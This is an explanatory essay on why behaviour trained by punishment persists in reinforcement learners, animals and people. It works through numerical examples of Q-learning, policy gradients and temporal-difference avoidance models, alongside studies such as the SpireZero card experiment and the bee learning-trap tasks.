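# Why behaviour trained by punishment persists after the punishment stops in reinforcement learners

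## Punishment, extinction and two kinds of learner

In the study of learning, punishment means an unpleasant outcome that follows an act and makes that act less frequent. It works on animals, people and computer programs that learn by trial and error, and the learner often goes on avoiding the act after the punishment has stopped. Psychologists have studied this persistence for decades, mostly in rats and dogs. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, provides the mathematics for describing it.

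Punishers for laboratory animals include footshock, puffs of air and bitter quinine in a pleasant drink; those for people also include loud noise, lost money and social exclusion (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018, *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*). A punisher that follows an act forbidden by a rule is called a sanction, and the period in which sanctions apply is called enforcement.

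Suppose two agents obey a rule equally well while it is enforced. When enforcement ends, the first soon starts breaking the rule, but the second keeps following it. The second may seem to have internalized the rule, and the first to have responded only to the penalty.

*Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat* (2020) reports a similar split among rats. The rats could press an extra lever to check which response was currently correct. When the experimenters began to shock wrong responses, all the groups checked more. When the shocks stopped, most went back to their earlier rate, but the "sign-trackers", rats that tend to approach a signal for food instead of the place where the food arrives, kept checking at a raised rate through all three blocks of shock-free tests. Something about how these rats learned kept the behaviour going, not a principle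 about checking, and the same could be true of the second agent.

### The orchard

Suppose an agent repeatedly visits an orchard of forbidden fruit. On each visit, it either takes a fruit or leaves it. A fruit is worth 1 to the agent, but while enforcement lasts, the agent is also fined 2 each time it takes one. Leaving the fruit has a value of 0.

| | Under enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
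| Take the fruit | 1 − 2 = −1 | +1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

So taking the fruit becomes better than leaving it on the day the fines stop. One feature of the set-up that matters here is that the fine is certain. If only half of the takings were fined, taking would be worth 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 on average, and one unfined fruit would be little evidence of a change. With a certain fine, one unfined fruit is enough to show that something has changed.

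Also, nothing in the orchard signals that the fines have stopped. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) illustrates obedience that depends on detection with drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate once they are past it. Drivers can do this because they know where the camera is. The agent in the orchard has no such cue, so it can find out that the fines have stopped only by taking a fruit or by getting the information some other way.

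In reinforcement learning, the *reward* is the number that the agent receives after an act. A fine lowers that number, so taking fruit under enforcement has a reward of −1. The *state* is the situation as the agent can perceive it. The orchard has one state, which is the same before and after enforcement ends, while a road with cameras has at least two. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an act in each state, such as "in the orchard, leave the fruit".

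The learner has to find a good policy by trying actions and observing the results, so it must sometimes choose an action other than the one it currently rates best. This is called *exploration*, and the exploration rate is how often the learner does it.

To rate acts at all, the simplest learners keep a running estimate of what each act has brought, conventionally written Q. After each try, the estimate moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

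Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and r − Q is the error in the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects in each update.

Suppose the agent took fruit freely before there were any fines, so that Q for taking is 1, and let α be 0.5. When enforcement begins, the first fined fruit brings r = −1, and the estimate drops to 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0. A second fined fruit lowers it to −0.5 and a third to −0.75. If the agent kept taking fruit, the estimate would approach −1.

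A smaller α gives the old estimate more weight. After the learner has taken n fruits, the old estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ in the new one. At α = 0.1, that weight is still about 35 per cent after ten fined fruits, and Q has fallen only to about −0.3.

When an outcome comes after several steps, the learner moves its value estimate for each step towards the immediate reward plus the stored value of the next state. Over repeated trips along a path, a punishment at the end therefore also lowers the values of the earlier steps.

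An estimate of this sort is called a *cached value* because it stores experience (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Only direct experience can change it. In the orchard, the agent updates only its estimate for the act it has just performed. If it leaves the fruit, it gets a new 0 for leaving, and its estimate for taking stays where the last fine put it.

### What each kind of learner stores

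A learner that works entirely from cached values is *model-free*. In the orchard it stores two numbers, about −1 for taking the fruit and 0 for leaving it, and (exploration aside) it picks the act with the larger number. It doesn't store why taking is bad. The −1 combines the fruit and the fine, so it could have come from a sweet fruit with a fine of 2 or from a rotten fruit with no fine.

A *model-based planner* stores the information it needs to calculate an act's value, and does the calculation when it has to choose. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) identifies two parts of this information: a transition function, which describes what each act leads to, and a reward function, which describes what the results are worth. In the orchard, the planner stores that taking leads to a fruit and a fine, that a fruit is worth 1, and that a fine is worth −2. Each time it faces the choice,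 it calculates that taking is worth −1. If the fine is removed from the model, the same calculation gives +1, even before the agent takes any fruit.

Early evidence that animals store something like a model came from rats in mazes. In experiments that Dolan and Dayan describe, some rats first explored a maze with no reward in it. When the maze later contained a reward, these rats learned the route to it faster than rats that had never seen the maze. A learner with only cached values would probably have gained nothing from the first phase, because no turn in it earned a reward.

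Planning takes a lot of computation, though, because the planner has to search a tree of possible acts and outcomes that grows quickly with every further step. The model-free learner relies on memory instead, and looking up a cached value takes almost no computation.

Dolan and Dayan treat the two as ends of a spectrum. In one choice task that researchers designed to tell them apart, a mixture of both gave the best account of what people did. So the terms name ways of choosing, and the same animal or program may use both. (Psychologists usually link model-free control with habit, but whether a particular behaviour is a habit takes a test of its own.)

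After punishment ends, a planner whose model still contains the fine will calculate a total of −1 and leave the fruit. For this reason at least, conditions are needed on the common claim, drawn from the contrast between the two kinds of learner, that model-free learners keep avoiding what was punished while planners stop avoiding it at once.

### Holding back and taking precautions

An agent that leaves the fruit alone because of past fines shows *suppression*, which means withholding an act because it was punished before. Psychologists also call this passive avoidance. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard experiment with rats. The experimenter puts a rat in the bright half of a two-part box and opens a door to the dark half. Rats prefer the dark, so the rat goes through and gets a shock. On later trials, it often stays in the light.

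*Active avoidance* is doing something to prevent a punishment. In another experiment in the same review, dogs learned to jump a barrier when a light came on, because a shock had earlier followed the light. The dog has to jump to stay safe, while the rat can do anything except enter one place.

Suppression and active avoidance can occur in a single task. In the computer game in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), players earned points from two options. One had a 20 per cent chance of bringing up a hostile spaceship, whose attack took a fifth of the player's points. The other sometimes brought up a harmless ship. Over three blocks, the players as a group came to prefer the safe option, which is suppression. On a random half of the ships' appearances, players could give up 50 points to raise a shield, and doing so against the hostile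 ship is active avoidance.

Suppression is easy to misread. A rat that gets shocked for pressing a lever may learn that pressing brings shock, but it may also just come to fear the lever or the whole box, and a frightened rat presses less regardless of what pressing leads to. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues therefore recommend giving the animal a second rewarded lever that never brings a shock. If the rat presses only the punished lever less, it has learned about the act. If it presses both levers less, general fear is the likelier cause.

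*Extinction* is the fading of a learned behaviour once the outcome that trained it stops. In the textbook case, a rat presses a lever for food, the food stops, and the pressing dies away. Punishment is different because the reward is still there. As *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (2018) points out, the animal still gets its food or drug for responding, but is also shocked. Once the shocks stop, responding brings the reward without the punishment.

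Extinction ends the effect of the old training in both kinds of avoidance, but it makes the act more frequent in one and less frequent in the other. When suppression extinguishes, the forbidden act returns, so the rat walks into the dark and the agent takes the fruit. When active avoidance extinguishes, the protective act fades, and the dog no longer jumps.

The rats that kept checking belong with the dogs, because the behaviour that persisted was a precaution. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues list extinction as rapid for punished acts and slow for active avoidance, so a finding about persistent precautions does not apply to the forbidden fruit in the orchard without further argument.

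### Complying with a rule and holding a norm

An *internalized norm* is a rule whose violation the agent treats as bad in itself, whether or not punishment follows. An agent *merely complies* when it obeys a rule because, and only as long as, it expects to do better by obeying.

The first definition is close to the one in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, where norms become goals in themselves, or part of what a person values, and motivate action regardless of sanctions. The second adapts what Baum and colleagues call a norm held as a price. "Comply" on its own implies neither definition. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, usefully treat "comply", "obey" and "follow" as interchangeable terms for doing what a norm prescribes, whatever the psychology behind it.

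In the orchard, an agent with the norm differs from one that merely complies because it subtracts an internal penalty c from the value of taking fruit. Under enforcement, taking is worth −1 to the agent that merely complies and −1 − c to the agent with the norm. Both leave the fruit, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. After enforcement ends, the actual value of taking is +1 for the first agent and 1 − c for the second. If c is 1.5, the second agent still has good reason to leave the fruit, but if c is 0.5, it has reason to take the fruit even though it holds the norm.

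Continued obedience does not guarantee a norm either. The words "by its own estimates" matter because estimates can be out of date. An agent with no c may leave the fruit alone long after the last fine because its cached value or its model still reflects the fines.

*How we learn social norms* (2023) also starts from the idea of following a norm from one's own motive rather than because of surveillance or sanction. But it allows that a new norm might be internalized as a cached default that a person falls back on when they lack alternatives or the situation is uncertain. A default like that, with no negative value attached to breaking it, would not count as an internalized norm under the definition above.

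*A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (2014) reports a stricter definition for artificial agents, in which internalization is a process that takes in norms and turns them into new goals for the agent. It also reports that internalization can be considered a measure of compliance, which is a much weaker definition.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (2022) treats intrinsic motivation to follow a norm as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it, for simplicity, by how sensitive compliance is to outside reward. That is a reasonable first measure, but in the orchard an agent with no norm and a stale estimate would score as intrinsically motivated, because it does not react when the fines stop.

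## Why a punished act is not tried again

A model-free learner has to perform an act to correct a low estimate of it, but the low estimate keeps it from performing the act. We can calculate how long this can last in the orchard, using a learning rate α of 0.1 and the same starting values as before, +1 for taking the fruit and 0 for leaving it.

### Seven fruits down and seven back

When enforcement begins, each fine moves the value of taking a fruit one tenth of the way from its current level towards −1. After n fines the value is −1 + 2(0.9)ⁿ, which first drops below 0 at the seventh fine. From then on the agent leaves the fruit, except when it explores. These rare explorations also bring fines, which push the value down to about −1 over a long period of enforcement.

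Then the fines stop. Each fruit now moves the value a tenth of the way towards +1, so after n unfined fruits

Q = 1 − 2(0.9)ⁿ

and this too crosses 0 at the seventh fruit. Counted in fruits, the agent unlearns exactly as fast as it learned.

The agent's estimate of the fruit's value takes many more visits to recover than it took to fall. While the estimate was falling, the agent took a fruit nearly every time, so about seven visits were enough. During recovery, it takes one only when it explores. Suppose it chooses at random between the two acts on 5 per cent of visits. It then takes a fruit on half of those, or one visit in 40, so seven fruits need about 280 visits. With 1 per cent random choices, recovery needs about 1,400 visits, and with none the agent never takes another fruit.

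The figure of 280 visits is an average, with a standard deviation of about 100. Until the agent has taken its seventh fruit, it leaves the fruit on 97.5 per cent of visits, just as it did under enforcement. After that, it takes the fruit on 97.5 per cent of visits. Somebody who watched the first 200 visits would usually see no sign that the avoidance was fading.

A *softmax* rule instead chooses each act with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours the act with the higher value. With β = 5 and a value of −1, the agent takes a fruit about once in 149 visits. That fruit raises the value to −0.8, which cuts the average wait for the next one to 56 visits. The later waits average 23, 11, 6, 3 and 2 visits, so the whole recovery takes about 250, more than half of them before the first fruit. The total rises steeply with β, to over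 25,000 visits at β = 10.

### What a long enforcement adds

Just after the agent abandons the fruit, the value of taking it is only about −0.04. If enforcement ended then, a single unfined fruit would raise the value to +0.06 and reverse the agent's choice. The agent needs the full seven unfined fruits only because enforcement continued and it kept incurring fines when it explored.

| Choices made at random | Visits per fruit | Recovery if fines stop at once | Recovery after long enforcement |
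|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 40 visits | 280 visits |
| 1% | 200 | 200 visits | 1,400 visits |
| 0% | no fruit | never | never |

The effect of longer enforcement is limited, though. About 20 fined explorations after the learner abandons the act are enough to make the full seven necessary, which takes about 800 visits at a 5 per cent exploration rate. Another ten thousand visits of enforcement would add nothing, because the value can't fall below −1.

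The agent that never explores stops trying the punished act after its seventh fine, so its estimate of the act's value stays at −0.04 permanently. This is the negative estimate closest to zero in the table, but it lasts the longest, so the strength of an agent's aversion is a poor guide to how long the aversion will last.

### Learners that adjust probabilities directly

Many artificial agents are *policy-gradient* learners, which adjust the probabilities of their acts directly instead of choosing by comparing cached values. They make an act more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average. Each act has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On average, an act's score changes at a rate equal to the act's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward under the current policy (Mei and Osband, 2026, *Delightful Gradients Accelerate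 Corner Escape*).

For the orchard after enforcement, let p be the probability of taking the fruit. Taking is worth 1 and leaving 0, so the average reward is p. The advantage of taking is 1 − p, and the advantage of leaving is −p. The score for taking therefore rises at the rate p(1 − p), the score for leaving falls at the same rate, and the gap between them grows at 2p(1 − p). A change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

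dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

For small p this is close to 2p². The first factor of p is there because the agent rarely takes the fruit and so rarely learns from it. The second is there because a small probability responds weakly to a change in the scores. Solving the equation shows that the time to get back to even odds is roughly 1/(2p), where p is the probability at the moment the fines stop. From 1 per cent it takes about 54 units of time, from 0.1 per cent about 506, and from 0.01 per cent about 5,009. (One unit is one update at a learning rate of 1, or ten updates at 0.1.)

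Under enforcement, taking is worth −1 instead of +1, so the same equation applies with its sign reversed. An agent that began at even odds and spent 500 units of time under fines therefore needs 500 units without fines to return to even odds. The recovery time for this learner has no upper limit, since each additional unit of enforcement adds one unit to it.

The problem can be worse when there are more than two acts. Suppose the orchard also has rotten windfalls worth −1, and that when the fines stop the agent leaves everything on 94 per cent of visits, eats a windfall on 5 per cent and takes a fruit on 1 per cent. The windfalls pull the average reward down to −0.04, which gives leaving a small positive advantage. Because the agent leaves so often, the score for leaving grows more than three times as fast as the score for taking, and taking a fruit becomes less likely even though it is the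 best act.

Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. In their simulation, three acts were worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner began with a 1 per cent chance of choosing the best one. Ordinary policy gradient first moved towards the second-best act and took over 7,000 updates to move away from it. An earlier paper, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), reports a run that stayed near a poor policy for about 8 million updates after a bad start.

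Mei and Osband's remedy weights each update by the act's advantage times its surprisal, a measure of how improbable the act was. Rare acts that turn out badly then have almost no influence, and in the simulation the learner escaped much sooner. The remedy would hardly help in the orchard with only two acts, because there are no windfalls to filter out and the remaining slowness comes from the fruit being rare.

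A learner can get into this state without any punishment. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained policy-gradient bidders in repeated auctions where a bid just under a threshold wins nothing. Some policies improved at first, then declined to near-zero reward and stayed there as informative outcomes became rare. Controlling the size of the updates helped the simplest method they tried, but some runs of a method that also learned value estimates still collapsed.

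### What shortens or lengthens the wait

Programs often learn by *replay*, storing past experience and training on random samples of it. Suppose the store holds the last 10,000 visits, all from the period of enforcement. The value of taking fruit then settles near the average reward of the stored takings, which reaches 0 only when half of them are unfined, after about 5,000 more visits. Without replay, the same agent would have needed 280 visits if it made 5 per cent of its choices at random. Replay can also speed up the change, but only if somebody knows that the fines have stopped and empties the store that day. The agent could then replay one unfined fruit seven times and move the value as far as seven unfined fruits would.

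An *entropy bonus* is an extra reward for keeping choices unpredictable. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, a bonus with a weight of 0.2 made the escape from a bad start much faster. In the orchard under enforcement, the best policy with that bonus still takes the fruit on 0.7 per cent of visits, the same rate as the softmax rule with β = 5. With a weight of 0.01, the rate would be under 10⁻⁴³, so in practice the learner would never take the fruit. The bonus keeps the learner trying a punished act only if its weight is large enough relative to the difference in reward between the choices.

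A large bonus wastes reward while nothing changes, which is a reason to vary it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive a rule in which the bonus's weight grows with the square root of the shift in the best policy. Across 12 tasks with several kinds of drift, their method sped up recovery after abrupt changes. Since a learner can't observe the shift directly, the method by default uses the learner's prediction errors as a sign of it. That sign would be missing in the orchard, because an agent that leaves the fruit expects 0 and gets 0 both before and after the fines stop.

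Designers also encourage exploration by starting every estimate too high, so that the learner keeps trying each act until experience lowers its estimate. If the value of taking started at +3, the agent would stop taking the fruit after 14 fines instead of seven. A long enforcement would still bring the value down to −1, because the initial optimism does not return once the fines have removed it. A bonus that grows with the time since the last try would renew the optimism and eventually send the agent back to the fruit.

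Most learners also *generalize*: what they learn in one situation changes their estimates in others. If the agent uses one estimate for ten orchards, taking fruit without a fine in any of them raises the estimate for all ten. The agent may even visit an orchard that never had fines. But a fine in one orchard lowers the estimate for all ten, so the agent may come to avoid fruit in orchards that never had fines.

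### The card that SpireZero gave up

*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers could reverse the change that made an agent avoid an act. They trained the agent, SpireZero, to play *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player computer game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. SpireZero learned only from its own games, by a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Its reward was 1 for a win, with small bonuses for progress, and it won 73 per cent of games at the highest difficulty. The game's developers regularly release updates that edit a known list of rules, and the researchers could undo each edit separately.

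One update weakened a card called Forgotten Ritual. The card used to give energy, which is spent to play other cards, whenever SpireZero played it. After the update, it gave energy only if SpireZero had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. This change accounted for almost all of the 10-percentage-point drop in win rate for the Ironclad, one of the game's characters. SpireZero regained its earlier win rate after three to five hours of further training, but it did so by giving up the card. It had been taking Forgotten Ritual at three of every four opportunities. That rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

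The researchers then restored the card's original rule. The adapted agent refused the card all 156 times it was offered, but these refusals came before any further training, so they show only what the agent had already learned. Its behaviour once training resumed is stronger evidence. SpireZero avoided the card for roughly 200 million decisions. It began to use the card again through the few occasions when the game itself put a copy into its hand during a fight, and the rate reached about half its former level after 400 to 500 million decisions. Wang and colleagues estimate that the agent took more than ten times as long to rediscover the card as to abandon it.

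The likely explanation for the difference is the one from the orchard. While the card was getting worse, SpireZero was taking it all the time, so it had plenty of evidence. When the card got better, SpireZero got almost no evidence until the game supplied some. The very small training updates can't explain the difference, because they slow learning in both directions. Exploration also stayed on, with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.01 throughout.

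This evidence comes from one card and one agent, but what happened after a later update fits the same pattern. The update strengthened 12 cards for another character. SpireZero had almost never taken eight of them before the update, and it still almost never took them after 300 million further decisions.

To check whether SpireZero understood the weakened card, the researchers collected positions in which it held both Forgotten Ritual and a card that could meet the new condition. It rarely wasted the ritual by playing it too early, and when the researchers made the enabling play for it, it often followed with the ritual. So it could recognize when the card would work, but it seldom made the enabling play itself.

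In another experiment, the researchers forced an agent to take every card it was offered from one family in half of its training games. They excluded these forced choices from the learning signal. In its other games, the agent began to choose cards from the family freely. It first adopted Stoke, which works alone, then Feel No Pain, which needs Stoke, and then Dark Embrace, which needs both. The experiment shows that an agent can come to choose an act after being forced to do it and play on with the results. It doesn't directly show that forcing would have brought back an abandoned card, because these cards had never become regular choices, whereas SpireZero had used Forgotten Ritual and then dropped it.

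A card that gets worse is a natural analogue of punishment rather than a social sanction. No rule forbade SpireZero to play Forgotten Ritual, and nobody penalized it for doing so, but playing the card stopped producing good results. The two are nearly equivalent for a learner that registers only how well its choices turn out, but the experiment provides no evidence about effects that depend on someone imposing the penalty.

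### The hot-stove effect

Researchers who study organizations have known about this kind of persistence for much longer. Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. In the story, as Fujikawa retells it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, a cat that burns itself on a hot stove will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March argued that people and firms may look averse to risk and change merely because they repeat what has worked. Learners who overrate an option discover the error because they keep choosing it, but they stop choosing an option they underrate, so that error persists.

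In the original version, nothing about the option changes, and the learner is only unlucky. Suppose there are no fines, but each fruit is either sweet (+3) or sour (−1) with equal chances, so a fruit is worth +1 on average. An agent with α = 0.5 that starts with the correct value of +1 falls to 0 after one sour fruit and to −0.5 after a second. If it never explores, it won't choose fruit again. With α = 0.1, the first seven fruits would all have to be sour for the same thing to happen.

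This fits Denrell and March's finding that the effect weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. But they also point out that such learners persist longer with options that really are bad. *Predator or provider?* reports a similar result from a model of wild animals that meet both harmless and dangerous humans. Animals that gave more weight to recent encounters became more likely to avoid humans, and once they avoided humans completely, they could not learn to stay.

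Slow learning helps less after a real punishment. In the original orchard, where every fine was certain, the agent's low estimate was correct until the fines stopped. An agent with α = 0.5 then needs two unfined fruits to recover from an estimate of −1, while the slow learner needs seven. Slow learning makes an agent less likely to give up a good act after bad luck, but it also delays the agent's return to an act that has become good.

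Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when learners sample a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely. He also showed that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate an option's expected value in this way, because those rules cannot replace the missing evidence.

### Learning traps in people

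Psychologists have reproduced the effect with volunteers. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) introduced a task in which people decide whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. In the usual version, approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, approaching a dangerous one loses 3, and avoiding a bee brings no points and no information. Only bees with a particular combination of two features are dangerous, such as two legs and single wings. Many people settle on a simpler rule, such as avoiding every two-legged bee, and so never find out that some two-legged bees are friendly. Rich and Gureckis call such a stable false belief a *learning trap*.

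Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, changed the rule partway through the experiment without telling the participants. In the example, two-legged bees with single wings would become friendly, and those with double wings would start to sting. Of the 21 people whose simple rule made them avoid both kinds, 19 never learned the new rule, and none noticed a change. They could not have detected it from their scores, because avoiding all two-legged bees earned 8 of a possible 12 points per block both before and after the change.

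These people went on avoiding one kind of bee after it had stopped punishing them. Their case only partly matches the orchard, because half of the two-legged bees still stung. A person who saw them all as one kind was right to stay away, since approaching one at random would have brought −1 on average. The avoidance persisted partly because people didn't explore and partly because they couldn't tell the bees apart.

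In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues warned people at the start that the bees' behaviour could change once. People who had already learned the correct rule did much better with the warning. But among those in the trap that hid the change, 93 per cent still followed a one-feature rule at the end, compared with 90 per cent without the warning.

Showing people the outcomes for the bees they avoid works best. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) showed some people the outcome for every bee and others only the outcomes for bees they approached. About 5 per cent of the first group ended up using a one-feature rule, compared with 21 per cent of the second. When the researchers also arranged the early bees so that a single feature seemed to predict the large losses, the figure rose to 43 per cent.

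Other remedies have had mixed results. Rich and Gureckis tried making individual bees more distinctive, adding randomness to the outcomes and hiding some features, but none of these helped people avoid the trap. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work in which people could compare their earnings with the best possible earnings. Frequent comparisons kept more people out of the trap, but the rule in that task never changed.

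In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) gave a similar task to adults and to children, including a group aged four to seven. Adults and children both expected a loss from an uncertain choice if it resembled one that had led to a loss before, but the children were more willing to try it anyway, and they learned the true rule more often. Adults learned like children when they were given the kind of evidence that children collect, so their difficulty came mostly from what they were willing to try.

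The threat of loss may matter in itself. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two identical bags, after rigging the first draws so that one bag seemed better. The false belief disappeared over 84 free draws when people were drawing for gains, but persisted when they were trying to avoid occasional losses. The remaining difference between their estimates for the two bags was small, about 7 percentage points, and people could sample either bag at any time.

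Watching somebody else can replace some of the missing experience. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues let trapped people watch which bees another player approached, without showing them the results. Nearly 40 per cent of those who watched a player using the correct rule later used it, while 93 per cent of those who watched a player using the same simple rule they already used stayed with it. In a second experiment, even watching a player use a different wrong rule helped some people to escape, presumably because it got them to approach bees they had been avoiding.

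In a similar study, *How does social learning affect trapped learners?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) also found that watching another player helped some trapped people, but most stayed trapped. They traced the difficulty to working out the other player's rule. Lack of trust wasn't the main problem, since people who correctly inferred the better rule almost always adopted it.

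## How avoidance protects itself from disproof

An agent that was fined for taking fruit and no longer takes it gets no evidence about whether the fines have stopped. In active avoidance, the agent does act and see the result. A dog that jumps a barrier to prevent a shock sees on every trial that no shock comes. But no shock would follow a jump whether the shocks were on or off, so the dog cannot learn from these results whether it still needs to jump.

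In the classic demonstration, published in 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne taught dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that had earlier come before a shock. They then stopped the shocks for good but kept sounding the buzzer. Krypotos and colleagues recount that the dogs were still jumping long afterward.

The experimenters also tried what psychologists call *response prevention*. They blocked the jump with a glass barrier, so that a dog met the warning, couldn't jump, and had the chance to find out that nothing followed. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) report in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* that this worked for seven of nine dogs, which stopped jumping after the barrier was removed.

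Punishing the jump can backfire. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reviewed experiments in which animals were shocked for making the response that had once prevented the shock. The response usually grew stronger at first, and later weakened in only some cases. One likely reason is that the shock comes in the same box after the same buzzer, so it renews the fear that made the dog jump. Solomon also describes a 1961 experiment in which Carlsmith trained some rats to run from shock and others to run from a loud horn, then used one or the other to punish running. Rats stopped running sooner when they were punished with the stimulus they had not been trained to run from.

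The dogs also persisted partly because the response they had to learn was a jump. Many dogs in this kind of box began avoiding reliably after 5 to 15 training trials. Dogs that had to lift a forepaw, which is close to a reflex when the paw gets a shock, needed roughly 200 to 600 trials. Solomon found that the responses animals learned fastest were also the slowest to extinguish.

### Fear as the motive

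Psychologists in the 1940s were puzzled by how a dog could learn to jump to avoid a shock, since a reward is normally an event and the result of a successful jump is that no shock occurs. Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory* proposed that a drop in fear rewards the jump, and that avoiding the shock is only a by-product. First, the dog comes to fear the buzzer because shock follows it. Second, jumping gets the dog away from the buzzer or turns it off, which reduces the fear.

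The theory does not easily explain why Solomon's dogs kept jumping after the shocks stopped. Each buzzer without a shock should weaken the fear. With less fear, a dog has less reason to jump and gets less relief from jumping, so the jumping should fade soon after the fear does.

*Chapter 10 Summary*, from an Oxford University Press textbook on learning, reports that the strength of avoidance does not match visible fear in other experiments either. Defenders of the theory replied that fear is an internal state or expectation, which need not show in behaviour. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since calm jumping no longer counts as evidence against it.

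Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals without a warning signal. Defenders of the theory argued that the passage of time serves as the signal. This idea proved useful because a reinforcement learner can treat each moment of a trial as a separate state.

### A chain of states

*A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) presents a model based on that idea. It uses temporal-difference learning, the rule that passes a punishment at the end of a path back to the earlier steps. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes the model step by step.

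When a light comes on, the animal enters State 1. If it stays put, its state advances with time alone, from State 2 through State 5 to State 6, where it receives a shock about ten seconds after the light came on. At any point before the shock, it can jump to the safe side with a small effort.

Suppose the animal can't jump yet. In the simplest version of the rule, the first shock lowers only the value of State 6. On the second trial the value of State 5 also falls, because State 5 leads to State 6, and by the sixth trial the bad value has reached the light. If the experimenters now allow jumping, a jump takes the animal from a state with a bad value to one with a neutral value. This improvement rewards the jump, much as relief does in Mowrer's theory.

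Suppose that when the shocks stop, States 2 to 6 each have a value of −1 and a jump carries a penalty of 0.05. The agent chooses between jumping and waiting by the softmax rule with β = 5, as in the orchard. At the light, jumping has a value of −0.05 and waiting has the value of State 2, which is −1, so the agent waits on about one trial in 117. To discover directly that State 6 is now harmless, it would have to wait five times in a row, which would happen about once in 20 billion trials.

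Avoidance does fade, but through late jumps. The agent occasionally hesitates at the light, enters State 2 and jumps from there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first late jump raises the value of State 2 from −1 to about −0.9, and the chance of hesitating again rises from one in 117 to one in 73. A second late jump raises it to one in 48. As the value of State 2 rises, the agent spends more time there and sometimes slips into State 3, whose value then rises in the same way. The agent jumps later and later, until it is still in place when the shock used to arrive. If the shocks were still on, it would now get one, and the bad values would spread back towards the light.

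Moutoussis and colleagues compared the model with rodents that had received shocks about ten seconds after a light, with no way to avoid them. The experimenters then turned the shocks off and, at the same time, let the animals jump. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, despite receiving no shocks. They kept jumping for many more trials, but by about trial 270 they were again staying put past the moment when the shock used to come.

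A precaution does not necessarily mean that there is a current threat. These animals learned the precaution entirely after the danger had ended, from values left by earlier shocks.

### What response prevention has to achieve

When the model's agent can't jump, it has to pass through all six states and finds no shock at the end. But the good news travels backwards along the chain, just as the bad news did. With the same numbers as before:

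| Shock-free passes | Value of State 6 | Value of State 2 | How often the agent would then wait at the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 trial in 117 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −1.00 | 1 trial in 116 |
| 30 | −0.04 | −0.82 | 1 trial in 49 |
| 60 | 0.00 | −0.27 | 1 trial in 4 |

After ten passes, the agent has learned a lot about State 6 and almost nothing about the moments just after the light. If it could jump again, it would jump as often as before. So a short spell of response prevention can fail even though the agent is learning throughout. A learner that updates several steps at once would need fewer passes.

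Prevention also does not have to continue until State 2 loses all its negative value. After 60 passes, the value is still negative, but the agent waits often enough to learn the rest by itself. Moutoussis and colleagues found the same in their simulation, where the bad values only had to shrink enough to "unstick" the agent's choices.

Animal experiments broadly agree. Vervliet and Indekeu report that in later studies with rats and milder shocks, response prevention made avoidance extinguish sooner than shock-free trials alone. But the avoidance never extinguished immediately, which suggests that the rats went back to avoiding for a while once they could again.

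### When nothing is surprising

In the chain model, the agent keeps jumping because it still assigns low values to the later states. An *actor-critic* learner can keep jumping even when it assigns no state a low value. The critic stores a value for each state, and the actor stores a preference for each action. Both learn from the same *prediction error*, which is the reward plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one.

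Suppose the buzzer has a value of −1 and safety has a value of 0. The first jump produces an error of 0 − (−1) = +1, which strengthens the actor's preference for jumping and leads the critic to raise the buzzer's value. If the critic corrects half of each error, the buzzer's value rises to −0.5, then −0.25, and the error halves with each jump. After ten jumps the error is about 0.001. The buzzer now reliably leads to a jump and the jump to safety, so the critic no longer predicts a bad outcome.

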